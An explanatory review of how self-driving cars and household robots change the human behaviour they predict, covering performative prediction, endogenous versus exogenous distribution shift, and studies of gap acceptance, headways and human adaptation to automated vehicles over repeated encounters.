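# When a robot changes the human behaviour it predicts: feedback loops and distribution shift in deployment

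## How a robot's actions change the behaviour it predicts

A robot that moves among people has to predict what they will do next. A self-driving car nearing a crossing has to allow for a pedestrian at the kerb who may step out, and a household robot that tidies up unasked has to guess what the resident will want. Engineers usually build these predictions from records of past behaviour. But people respond to robots by slowing down, walking round them, or learning after a few encounters that a particular kind of car always stops. The records therefore depend partly on how the robot behaved while it collected them. When engineers change the robot's behaviour, the old records still describe how people responded to the way it behaved before.

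This is a case of what machine-learning researchers call performative prediction, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it predicts. Their usual examples are bank lending and route planning. A robot's predictions change people's behaviour through its physical movements, often within seconds, and a bad forecast can lead to a collision or leave a car stuck at a busy junction.

### The car, the pedestrian and the loop

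*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example in which a car drives towards a pedestrian who may step into the road. In the car's software, a predictor forecasts what nearby people will do in the next few seconds, for instance that this pedestrian will keep walking along the pavement. A planner uses the forecast to choose the car's speed and steering. Together they produce the car's policy, the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. An encounter is one meeting between the car and a person.

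In practice, the predictor and planner may not be clearly separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company's account of its own system, describes a single component that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car. The distinction is still useful because a change to either prediction or planning changes the policy, which is all that pedestrians encounter.

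Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the pedestrian's movement from one instant to the next as

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, x_t, u_t, \nu_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the pedestrian's state (position and velocity, say), $x_t$ is the car's state, $u_t$ is what the car is doing with its pedals and steering, and $\nu_t$ stands for the pedestrian's own intentions, which the car cannot observe. The two middle terms cause the trouble. Without them the pedestrian would walk the same path whatever the car did, so the software could forecast first and plan afterwards. With them, the plan depends on the forecast while the behaviour to be forecast depends on the plan. The paper calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

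Suppose engineers start cautiously and have a car's planner allow for a pedestrian straying up to two metres from the predicted path. The predictor forecasts a straight walk along the pavement, the planner slows the car to keep its margin, and the pedestrian, seeing a slow car, crosses at an easy pace or waits. After many such encounters, the car's logs show that pedestrians stray much less than two metres, so the engineers reduce the margin and perhaps retrain the predictor on the new logs. The smaller margin lets the car drive past faster, but the evidence for it came from people facing a slow car. Some of those who would have strolled across may now hesitate, stop halfway or turn back. The engineers then have to recalculate the margin, which again changes how the car drives. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets such margins from past errors, loses its guarantee when the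 car's driving changes, because it assumes that old and new encounters are interchangeable.

Commercial fleets routinely run this kind of cycle. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company drives millions of miles a week, picks out the events worth studying, labels them automatically, retrains its models, and checks the result in simulation and then against its safety framework. Waymo's account of 2025 adds that the company once relied heavily on data from manual driving, and that its autonomous mileage now far exceeds that. This probably helps the predictor, which now trains on responses to the software's own driving, but it also ties the training data more closely to whichever version of the software gathered them. Waymo calls the cycle virtuous, and it may well be, but the mileage alone cannot establish that because much depends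 on how people respond to each new version.

### Three time scales

Some human responses to a robot are much faster than others. The fastest is a reaction, a change in what someone does during an encounter because of what the robot does in it. For example, a driver brakes to let in an automated car that has started to move into their lane. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator reacted significantly differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, did not yield, or adjusted to the driver.

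Adaptation is a slower change in how a person responds to the robot, learned over many encounters or picked up from others. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) extend the merging example in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. The first few times the car moves into the lane, the driver slows down. After several more merges, the same driver may accelerate instead, to pass the car or to keep it out. The paper attributes the failure of earlier methods to their model of the person, which works at first but then fails because it predicts the same response to the same robot action every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues instead assume that each robot action affects both the person's immediate response and their "latent strategy", an unobserved variable that summarises how the person currently responds to the robot.

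The habits of a whole population change most slowly. Sagheb and colleagues note that as automated cars become common, people form new expectations about how closely they can follow other vehicles and place more of the responsibility for avoiding incidents on the automated car. This is still adaptation, but it can reach people who have never encountered an automated car. A pedestrian's behaviour at a first encounter may already reflect what they have heard from friends or the news.

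When a pedestrian reacts to a faster car, their behaviour changes but the function $f$ in the equation above stays the same. In adaptation, $f$ itself changes, so the pedestrian would respond differently even to the old car at the old speed.

A predictor can use old logs to learn some of the ways people react to a car. If the logs record the car's motion alongside the pedestrian's, the predictor can learn that people tend to wait for faster cars, provided that the old policy sometimes drove fast. The logs contain no examples of reactions to a manoeuvre the old policy never made. If the predictor ignores the car's motion, it can only reproduce the average response to the old style of driving.

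People's adaptation to the car over repeated encounters is harder to recover from logs. If the logs store encounters as separate clips, with nothing to connect one person's first crossing to their thirtieth, the predictor learns a mixture of newcomers' and experienced pedestrians' behaviour, in whatever proportion they appeared on the street. Linking the clips would help, but it would only show how people learned about the policy the car was using at the time. Logs also capture the population's habits only as they were during recording. Newer logs will contain new habits, but only after the car has already driven among people who have them.

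The same gap appears outside traffic. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) study household robots that decide for themselves what to do, and point out that researchers typically test such robots against recorded routines or a fixed model of the resident. A fixed resident never changes a routine because the robot has already done a task. Patel and Chernova built a simulated resident that does adapt, using a large language model. With this resident, the performance of the leading earlier methods dropped sharply, and some made more work than they saved. The size of the drop may not carry over to real homes, since the resident was not a person. The reason for the drop should still apply, because a record of a routine that the robot never affected contains no responses to the robot. Waymo makes a similar complaint about replaying recorded traffic in simulation, where the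 surrounding cars move but are "completely indifferent to your actions".

### Endogenous and exogenous shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the literature on performative prediction, divides it by cause. Exogenous shift comes from outside the system, such as, for the car, a new city, the first snow, or a law that gives pedestrians priority. Endogenous shift comes from the system's own deployment, here from the robot's policy or a change in it, as when more people step out because the cars have become gentler. The two can look identical in the logs, since a new law and a new software release could produce the same rise in the share of pedestrians who step out. Telling them apart takes a comparison, for example with streets where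 only one of the two changed.

The review also separates covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. Reaction and adaptation correspond to these two types of shift if the predictor takes the car's speed as an input. A faster policy then mainly causes covariate shift, because there are more encounters at high speed but people respond to speed as before, while adaptation causes concept shift. If the predictor does not take the car's speed as an input, even reaction alone will look like concept shift, because a pedestrian standing in the same place now behaves differently and none of the predictor's inputs account for the change.

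Retraining works well for a one-time exogenous shift. Suppose a company moves its self-driving cars to a city where people cross against the lights more often. The predictor makes errors, the engineers retrain it on local logs, and the errors fall. The pedestrians' habit did not depend on the predictor, so it is unchanged when the retrained version is deployed.

When the shift is endogenous, a retrained model can change the behaviour it has just learned. Suppose that in logs from human-driven cars, 20 in 100 waiting pedestrians step out in front of an approaching car. A company deploys a predictor with that figure, but its car brakes more readily than human drivers do, and 40 step out. The engineers retrain the predictor to forecast 40. The car's planner then brakes even earlier, and 50 step out. They retrain to 50 and observe 55. Each version fits the latest data but is out of date on release.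 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, retraining on the new distribution soon leads back to the same problem, and a model that is no longer the best one stays in use in the meantime. In this example the error halves with every round, from 20 to 10 to 5, but it could grow if pedestrians responded more strongly to the car's braking.

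It would be too simple to conclude that exogenous shift is the easy kind. Real streets have both, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture down directly:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\theta$ is the deployed model, and $\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)$ is the distribution of data at time $t$ once the model is in use. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside part. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the most recent data is effective when the shift is mild and ineffective when it is unpredictable. If nine in ten pedestrians ignore how the car drives, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.9 and the feedback is weak, which makes retraining more likely to work. But if the outside part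 changes unpredictably, retraining fails even when nobody responds to the car.

### Yielding and pushing in

The feedback loop can run in more than one direction, depending on how the robot behaves. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, summarise the worry from earlier work that if a robot stops whenever something is in its path, pedestrians quickly learn that they can push in front of it, and in a crowded place it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the Freezing Robot Problem. In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental-studies scholar, used game theory to make the argument, as UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes. Anyone crossing in front of a human driver weighs the time saved against the chance that the driver is distracted, drunk or malicious. If the car is certain to stop, people can cross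 without that risk. Millard-Ball thought that whole urban neighbourhoods might reorganise around pedestrians as a result, or that planners might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking.

That prediction came from a model, but some evidence from drivers points the same way. For example, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which participants accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle, apparently to exploit its defensive driving.

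Fybish and Susnjak would class this as a self-fulfilling loop. The predictor forecasts that people will step out, the car stops, more people learn to step out, and the forecast comes true more often. An engineer who looked only at prediction error might be satisfied, because the predictor could be very accurate even while the car is stuck at the crossing.

Companies have commercial reasons to leave that position. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco. Electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports, citing Ludwick, that cars that drive too passively can disrupt traffic. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told the Journal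 that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. He guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. That one crossing changed his idea of the car, though the article doesn't report whether he now crosses differently. Logs from the earlier, more passive software presumably contain few crossings like his.

A robot car that merges aggressively can make human drivers more or less likely to give way. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that a driver who meets an aggressive car may become more defensive and leave it room, which makes the car's prediction that the driver will give way self-fulfilling. If the driver instead learns to speed up and block the car, acting on that prediction eventually makes it false. Logs of the first few merges cannot show which will happen, because the driver slows down at first in both cases.

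Soni and Fox tried a policy between the two extremes. Their small passenger vehicle plays a game called Sequential Chicken, in which vehicle and pedestrian approach each other in short steps and each chooses at every step to go slow or fast. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that the vehicle won't, so pedestrians cannot count on it to stop. In the trial, 27 people made 20 crossings each and yielded more often as the vehicle got closer, much as the game predicts. The best fit implied that they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. This is plausible because the vehicle was limited to 0.2 metres per second and carried a safety passenger holding a cut-off switch. The fitted curve pools the crossings, so it shows how people react as the vehicle approaches but not whether they became more likely to yield over the 20 crossings.

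## Measuring whether people treat the robot differently

A team about to deploy a robot car can begin by comparing how people behave towards the robot with how they behave towards a human driver in the same situation. If drivers usually leave a gap of two seconds when they merge in front of an ordinary car but only one and a half seconds in front of the robot, a predictor trained on ordinary traffic will overestimate the gap the robot gets.

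The main difficulty is keeping the situation the same. Ideally, the same person would meet the same vehicle on the same road at the same speed, and only the driver would change. These conditions don't occur on public streets, so researchers either stage encounters on a test road or in a simulator, or search traffic recordings for encounters between human drivers that resemble the robot's in speed, road type and traffic density. Both methods compare matched encounters, but the match is usually much closer when the encounters are staged.

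### Gaps, headways and time to collision

For merging and crossing, the usual measure is the accepted gap, the distance or time that a person leaves between themselves and the vehicle they move in front of. People can only accept gaps that occur in the traffic, so accepted gaps depend on the traffic as well as on people's boldness. The critical gap, the smallest gap that a given person would accept, is closer to what the team wants to know, but researchers have to estimate it from the gaps people accepted and rejected, or ask people to indicate it.

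For one vehicle following another, there are two common measures. If $g$ is the distance between the bumpers, $v_F$ the follower's speed and $v_L$ the leader's, then

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{g}{v_F}, \qquad \text{time to collision} = \frac{g}{v_F - v_L}$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind another, has a headway of two seconds. (Strictly, this is the time gap, since headway also counts the length of the leading vehicle, but researchers do not always keep to the distinction.) If the leader is travelling at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds, assuming neither car changes speed or course. If both are travelling at 10, time to collision has no value because the gap is not closing. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* cites work by Vogel, in which a short headway indicates potential danger even when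 time to collision has no value, while a small time to collision indicates a conflict that is already developing.

Researchers also measure how much the follower's speed fluctuates, using speed variance or "volatility". A steadier speed is generally safer, but a follower's speed depends heavily on the leader's, so a follower may be steady only because its leader is.

### What else differs between a robot and an ordinary car

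Robot cars don't drive on a random sample of roads. In *FollowNet*, a benchmark that combines several car-following datasets, the Waymo recordings come mainly from slow urban streets and have the smallest average spacing. The recordings from Lyft, another company that tested self-driving cars, have the largest. Comparing either fleet with human drivers on an expressway would therefore mostly measure differences between the roads.

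*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* found that human drivers kept shorter and less variable headways behind automated vehicles than behind ordinary cars. It used the Lyft data together with NGSIM, an older American collection of filmed traffic, and its statistical model controls for road type, lane, time of day and data source. But NGSIM contains no automated vehicles, so separating the effect of the automated vehicle from differences between the datasets depends on the ordinary cars in the Lyft recordings.

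Robots also drive differently from humans, and people may be reacting to that difference. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted a standard car-following model to human drivers and to cars with adaptive cruise control. Some of the automated cars had a fitted stopping distance of 15 to 20 metres, compared with less than 5 metres for most people. Two individual vehicles could differ by more than the averages for automated and human-driven cars did, so a result for one make of robot may not hold for another. A Chinese analysis of naturalistic driving, *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior* (2023), found that automated leaders made the cars behind them steadier mainly by keeping their own speed steadier. This effect doesn't require the following drivers to know or care that the leader is automated.

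The type of vehicle matters too, since drivers may follow a tall van differently from a small car whether or not a robot is driving it. People can only treat a vehicle as a robot if they recognise it as one. Rooftop sensors and company markings help them recognise it, but also make the vehicle look unusual.

A team setting a margin for its own car on its own streets should keep these differences, because it needs to know how people behave around that car, including its sensors and driving style. The team has to separate the causes if it wants to find out why people behave that way or predict what will happen after a software update.

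### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, from May 2026, uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings by Waymo's cars. The cars track the vehicles around them, so a single recording can show one driver cutting in front of the Waymo and another in front of a different vehicle. The researchers kept 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each, from highways and main roads, and used a detector with eight conditions to find cut-ins. These included that the cutting-in car had to cross from the next lane, enter within 25 metres of the vehicle behind and finish ahead of it. The detector found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of other vehicles within 75 metres of it.

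The researchers compared two separate groups of events from the same set of recordings. They did not match each Waymo cut-in with a human counterpart, although the paper calls the result a paired measurement.

The median gap at the moment of entry was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 7.80) and 9.57 metres in front of other vehicles (9.14 to 9.99). A two-metre difference is very unlikely to be chance in samples this large, but the two groups overlap heavily. Cohen's $d$, which measures the difference between the averages in standard deviations, is −0.22, a small effect by the usual convention. Cliff's delta, which compares every event in one group with every event in the other, is −0.14. This means that in a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time.

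Drivers left gaps of less than ten metres more often when cutting in front of the Waymo (68.0% of cut-ins) than in front of other vehicles (51.8%). Gaps of less than five metres were less common with the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), so drivers were not simply bolder with it. The researchers suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking may prevent some of the very short gaps.

Speed is a confounder, because the median cutting-in car was travelling at 51.7 km/h in front of the Waymo and 37.7 km/h elsewhere. The researchers repeated the comparison using only events in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. That left 291 cut-ins in front of the Waymo, with a median of 7.51 metres, and 1,007 elsewhere, with a median of 9.25 metres, so the difference in speed does not account for most of the result. They did not match on traffic density or kind of vehicle.

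Some of the other figures are harder to trust. The paper defines minimum distance as the smallest separation during the lane change, so it should never exceed the gap at entry, yet its medians are 12.10 and 13.21 metres, well above the entry gaps. The paper also defines a positive speed difference to mean that the car cutting in is faster, and so pulling away, but it interprets the larger difference in front of the Waymo (6.90 against 3.83 km/h) as drivers approaching it at a higher closing speed. Cars pulling away would explain why time to collision has a value in only 61 of the 706 Waymo events, but the paper attributes the missing values to the Waymo being at least as fast as the car cutting in. These problems do not directly undermine the gap at entry, but they are a reason to wait for someone to repeat the analysis.

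A more basic difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the Waymo keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead. This may create openings that a human driver would have closed. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that Waymo's cars follow other vehicles differently from human drivers. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examined 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset and classed a larger share of automated cars than of human drivers as cooperative, both when changing lanes and when letting others in. The paper presents this as a demonstration of method and draws no conclusions about traffic, because of known inaccuracies in the dataset.

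Waymo published the dataset in 2021, before it made its cars more assertive, so any recordings from that release show how people behaved around the earlier software. The researchers recommend that planners add a buffer of at least two metres, to match the difference they measured. It seems safer to conclude only that a predictor for a robot car should not use cut-in gaps from ordinary traffic. Adding the buffer would also change the car's policy, which might change the gaps.

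### Field tests of gaps and headways

A field test in the Netherlands varied a car's appearance and kept the driving the same. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 men drove their own cars on a straight rural road and repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius, always with the same professional driver. In some runs he held the wheel where participants could see his hands. In the others he held it low down, and the car carried a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. The researchers had shown participants pictures of both versions beforehand, and all 18 said they could tell them apart.

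As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. The critical gaps they indicated were significantly smaller when the car looked automated. Participants also pulled back in closer to the supposedly automated car after overtaking it. When they followed the car, however, their headway did not differ significantly, with half keeping a longer headway behind the "automated" car and half a shorter one.

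Soni and colleagues attribute the pattern to which vehicle has to keep a safe distance. When a driver pulls out or cuts back in, the vehicle behind has to respond, and participants apparently expected a self-driving car to do that well. When participants were following, they had to keep the distance themselves. What they read about the car also affected their behaviour. Among participants who read that it detected its surroundings fully and avoided risks, the average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. A warning that it might miss things had no significant effect.

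The test shows that a label alone can change what drivers say they would do. It is less clear how far this applies to real traffic, because the participants were experienced drivers, mostly with technical backgrounds, and they signalled the gap with a hand instead of pulling out. They could also see a person in the driver's seat, which some found reassuring. The result on following is weaker than the one on gaps, because the satellite positions were only accurate to about four metres.

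An American experiment did roughly the reverse. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) had people follow an automated Chevrolet Bolt that looked the same whether it drove like a person or like a machine. According to Soni and colleagues, the nine drivers kept smaller headways and drove more smoothly behind the automated car. That fits a later analysis of the same data, described by Chung and colleagues, in which drivers' behaviour was less uncertain behind the automated car. In *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic*, Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) had nine drivers follow an automated vehicle that used either a human speed profile or its own. Behind the automated profile, the drivers' speed and acceleration fluctuated less and their time to collision improved. In both experiments, people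 could have driven more smoothly without thinking about automation.

*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), varied whether drivers could tell that the car ahead was automated. Ten drivers each made 14 runs at up to 60 km/h. According to Chung and colleagues, the drivers responded differently only when they could identify the automated car. Those who believed in the technology kept smaller headways behind it, sceptics kept larger ones, and people with no strong view drove as usual. With equal numbers of believers and sceptics, the average difference could have been close to zero even though most drivers had changed their behaviour. A simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, found significant changes in over 90% of participants, but again not all in the same way. A team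 that reports only averages could miss this variation, which a predictor needs to account for.

Some results from recorded traffic disagree with the field tests. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied following and passing on highways and found that at high speed, drivers left automated vehicles more distance and time. They note that earlier field tests took place at low speeds.

Later summaries have also misreported these results. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* says the Dutch test found shorter following headways, although Soni and colleagues found no such difference. It also says Rahmati and colleagues found increased speed variance, where Soni and colleagues record smoother driving. It reports that Wen and colleagues, using Waymo recordings in 2022, found shorter headways and higher volatility behind automated vehicles. The volatility claim conflicts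 with the field tests, and given the other two errors it would be unwise to rely on it. Chung and colleagues describe another analysis by Wen and colleagues, which inferred drivers' preferences from their movements and found that those preferences differ behind automated vehicles.

The evidence that people leave smaller gaps is most consistent when they move in front of an automated vehicle. When drivers follow one, whether they leave a smaller or larger gap seems to depend on speed, how the vehicle drives and what they think of it.

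### When the traffic changes but the drivers don't

Gaps can also change because people meet a different mix of vehicles, even if they treat each kind as before. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, tested this with 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver was due to make four drives of about eight minutes along the same motorway, in random order, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the surrounding traffic. They measured the share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

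That share fell from 28.5% with the fewest trucks to 18.1% with the most, while the time people spent behind trucks rose from 7.8% to 47.6% of all following time. People kept longer gaps behind trucks. In drives that included both kinds of leader, they spent 13.2% of their time behind trucks at under 1.5 seconds, compared with 28.3% of their time behind cars. Behind either kind of leader, the share did not change significantly as trucks became more common, so the overall fall does not show that people become more careful as automation spreads.

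If $s$ is the share of following time behind trucks, the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$E = (1-s)\,E_{\text{car}} + s\,E_{\text{truck}}$$

If the two rates stay at 28.3% and 13.2% and only $s$ changes, the result is about 27% with the fewest trucks and 21% with the most. The change in traffic accounts for about six of the ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole effect to it, because truck numbers have no statistically significant effect once they control for time spent behind trucks. The remaining four points may well be chance. But short gaps were also somewhat less common behind each kind of leader at 80% than at 20%, and a study of this size could have missed a modest change in how people drove.

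The experiment cannot show whether people treat automated trucks differently from trucks with human drivers, because every truck in it was automated. The longer gaps behind trucks also may not occur on real roads. Chen and colleagues note that road studies have found drivers following light trucks and vans more closely than cars, and that people tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality. They also cite a 2026 simulator study by Reddy and colleagues, which found shorter headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones.

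Operators of a robot fleet can avoid mistaking a change in the mix of vehicles and roads for a change in people's behaviour by reporting gaps separately for each kind of vehicle and road, and by checking whether the mix has changed. Following the same people across conditions also helps. In the truck experiment, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the road layout, the number of trucks and the order of the drives together explained 2 to 10% of the variation in the main outcomes. In the Waymo recordings, different people cut in front of different vehicles, so some of the two-metre difference could come from differences between those people.

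### Pedestrians and cyclists

The evidence on people outside cars is less settled. Soni and colleagues reviewed the work up to 2022 and found no consensus on whether it matters that pedestrians and cyclists can recognise a vehicle as automated. What people have heard about automated cars seems to matter, as it did for the Dutch drivers. In one experiment they cite, cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after being told negative things about such cars.

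A matched test for pedestrians could copy the Dutch design. The same car would approach a crossing at the same speed, with and without the sensor and sticker, and researchers would record when people step out. They would also need to vary how early the car brakes, to separate the effect of the sensor and sticker from the effect of the driving. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (2025) used a similar design for drivers at a simulated junction, with automated cars that were more defensive, less defensive or human-like. At a real crossing, researchers would also have to record the people who waited, because data on those who stepped out would include only the gaps they accepted.

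### What a difference at one moment leaves open

Suppose a team has done all this well and finds that drivers cut in two metres closer to its robot. Write $m(\pi, t)$ for the typical gap that people leave in front of a vehicle with policy $\pi$ at time $t$. The team has measured

$$m(\text{robot}, t) - m(\text{human}, t)$$

Showing that people have changed requires comparing their behaviour around the robot at two times, $m(\text{robot}, t_2) - m(\text{robot}, t_1)$, with the same policy on the same roads. If drivers leave two metres less space, a comparison at a single time can't show whether they did so from the first day or picked up the habit over a hundred merges.

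The difference also doesn't show that the robot's policy caused it. To show that, the team would have to run old and new software on the same streets at the same time. In the Dutch test, participants accepted smaller gaps even though the car drove the same way in both conditions. Their expectations may have come from the behaviour of other automated cars, or just from the idea of one. If the same is true on the road, a new policy might not affect the difference until people noticed that the robot was behaving differently.

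A difference of zero would not be conclusive either. If drivers had learned from robots that they could cut in more closely, and had started doing it to everyone, the gaps in front of robots and human drivers would have shrunk by the same amount.

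## Measuring whether people change over repeated encounters

Measuring behaviour around the same robot at two times can show that people have changed. To show that the robot is the cause, a team also needs an estimate of how much they would have changed anyway, which it can take from their behaviour around human drivers. With $m(\pi, t)$ again standing for the typical gap that people leave in front of a vehicle with policy $\pi$ at time $t$, the team calculates

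$$\Delta = \big[m(\text{robot}, t_2) - m(\text{robot}, t_1)\big] - \big[m(\text{human}, t_2) - m(\text{human}, t_1)\big]$$

Suppose that over a year the gap in front of the robot shrinks from 8 metres to 7, and the gap in front of human drivers from 10 to 9.5. The half-metre change for human drivers reflects a change in traffic generally, and subtracting it from the robot's one metre leaves half a metre that is specific to the robot. This remainder is a difference-in-differences estimate. It is too small if people carry habits over from robots to human drivers, because the subtraction then removes part of the robot's effect.

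Teams can get these measurements in three ways. The first is to run repeated trials with the same people, usually in a simulator, and keep the robot's policy fixed. Any change must then come from the participants, although practice or boredom can cause it as well as the robot. The second is to observe traffic in the field for months or years. This captures behaviour under real risk, but seldom tracks the same people. If a fleet keeps expanding into new districts, data from newcomers can hide changes in people who have encountered the cars many times. The third is to compare behaviour before and after a change in the robot's software. This links changes in behaviour more closely to the robot, as long as the team knows the release date and nothing else changed around that time.

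### Thirty-six drives beside the same robot

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had each participant share a simulated road with an automated car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and the settings in random order. Ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and then chose what to do from a menu. The researchers had recruited 12 people in person and 63 online, and kept those who correctly answered questions about the procedure.

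The car chose its actions by solving a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. It picked the actions that would earn it the most if the person then made the response that was best for them. The rewards at each moment were

$$r_{\text{robot}} = -v - 10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]$$

$$r_{\text{human}} = v - 10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{off road}] - 100\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]$$

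where $v$ is the speed of the participant's car and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints "on road" in the second formula, presumably by mistake, since participants earned points for staying on the road.) The car therefore gained by making the person slow down, for example by moving into their lane, provided it did not cause a crash. Its model of the person stayed the same throughout, so it went on using the same tactics after people had seen them several times.

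The researchers compared each person's first and last encounters. Online, they recorded whether people chose to pass the car or yield to it. In person, they measured lane progress, the distance people covered along the road in a fixed time. A negative statistic means the later value was higher.

| Setting | Online: choosing to pass | In person: lane progress |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |
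| Highway | significant increase | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | significant increase | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |

People yielded to the car less often by the end than at first, except in the online roundabout trials, where the change was not significant. Sagheb and colleagues note that participants rarely yielded there, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. If nearly everyone passes the car on the first attempt, the share who pass can hardly rise, so this null result is weak evidence against adaptation.

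The in-person drivers showed their clearest change at the same roundabout. The contrast may arise because lane progress can rise even among people who always pass, if they hesitate less. The separate in-person results are also safer to use than the combined one, because its 29 degrees of freedom imply 30 pairs of measurements from only ten people, and the three pairs from each person are not independent.

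Participants might simply have become better at driving in the simulator. To guard against this, the researchers had them practise without any automated cars until they reached expert-level scores. Participants could learn steering and speed control this way, but not how to drive near another car in this game, or that the only penalty for a collision was lost points. A control group that met an unobtrusive car 36 times would have helped to separate learning about the game from learning about the robot.

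The rewards probably made the effect larger than it would be on a road. The car was trying to slow other drivers down, which an ordinary automated car has no reason to do for its own sake. The drivers earned points for progress and could see their score throughout, so they had a strong reason to find a way past. A commuter who loses a second to a merging robot has much less reason to do so. The study is good evidence that people can learn to discount a predictable manoeuvre within a dozen encounters of the same kind, but it gives little idea of how quickly commuters would.

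The 2025 paper by Sagheb and colleagues reports these results again, alongside newer studies of how a robot might keep its influence, so the two papers do not independently confirm the decline.

### Learning to push a cautious car aside

An earlier experiment did have a comparison group. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the rounds. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

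For the 18 people in the control group, the automated car always backed off to avoid a collision, even when it had the right of way. For the other 37, it drove just as cautiously until the person "bullied" it, by forcing it off the bridge when it had the right of way or by blocking it until time ran out. In the next round, it crept across the bridge and held the person up for 18 seconds, so they could earn at most two cents. If the person behaved fairly in that round, the car became cautious again.

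About 15% of participants never bullied the car. Among the rest, those in the control group usually took a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, and then tended to exploit it at every opportunity. In the other group, most people whom the car punished stopped bullying it after a few rounds. In a survey afterwards, only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group. Many people in the control group evidently knew they were taking advantage of the car.

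Both groups played the same game for the same pay, so practice alone can't account for the difference between them. The difference must come from how the cars behaved, which includes their honking. The punishing car honked while someone was bullying it and throughout the next round, and Cooper and colleagues say that isolating the effect of the honking would require further experiments. Survey comments suggest that the lost money mattered more than the honking.

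Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that robots quickly lose their ability to influence people. That fits the car that always backed off, but the car that retaliated changed most people's behaviour and was still doing so several rounds later.

A robotaxi could not easily retaliate on a real street. It would have to recognise the person at their next encounter, and blocking a road for 18 seconds would also delay everyone else waiting. As with the 36 drives, nobody in the bridge game could get hurt, and participants earned money by going faster.

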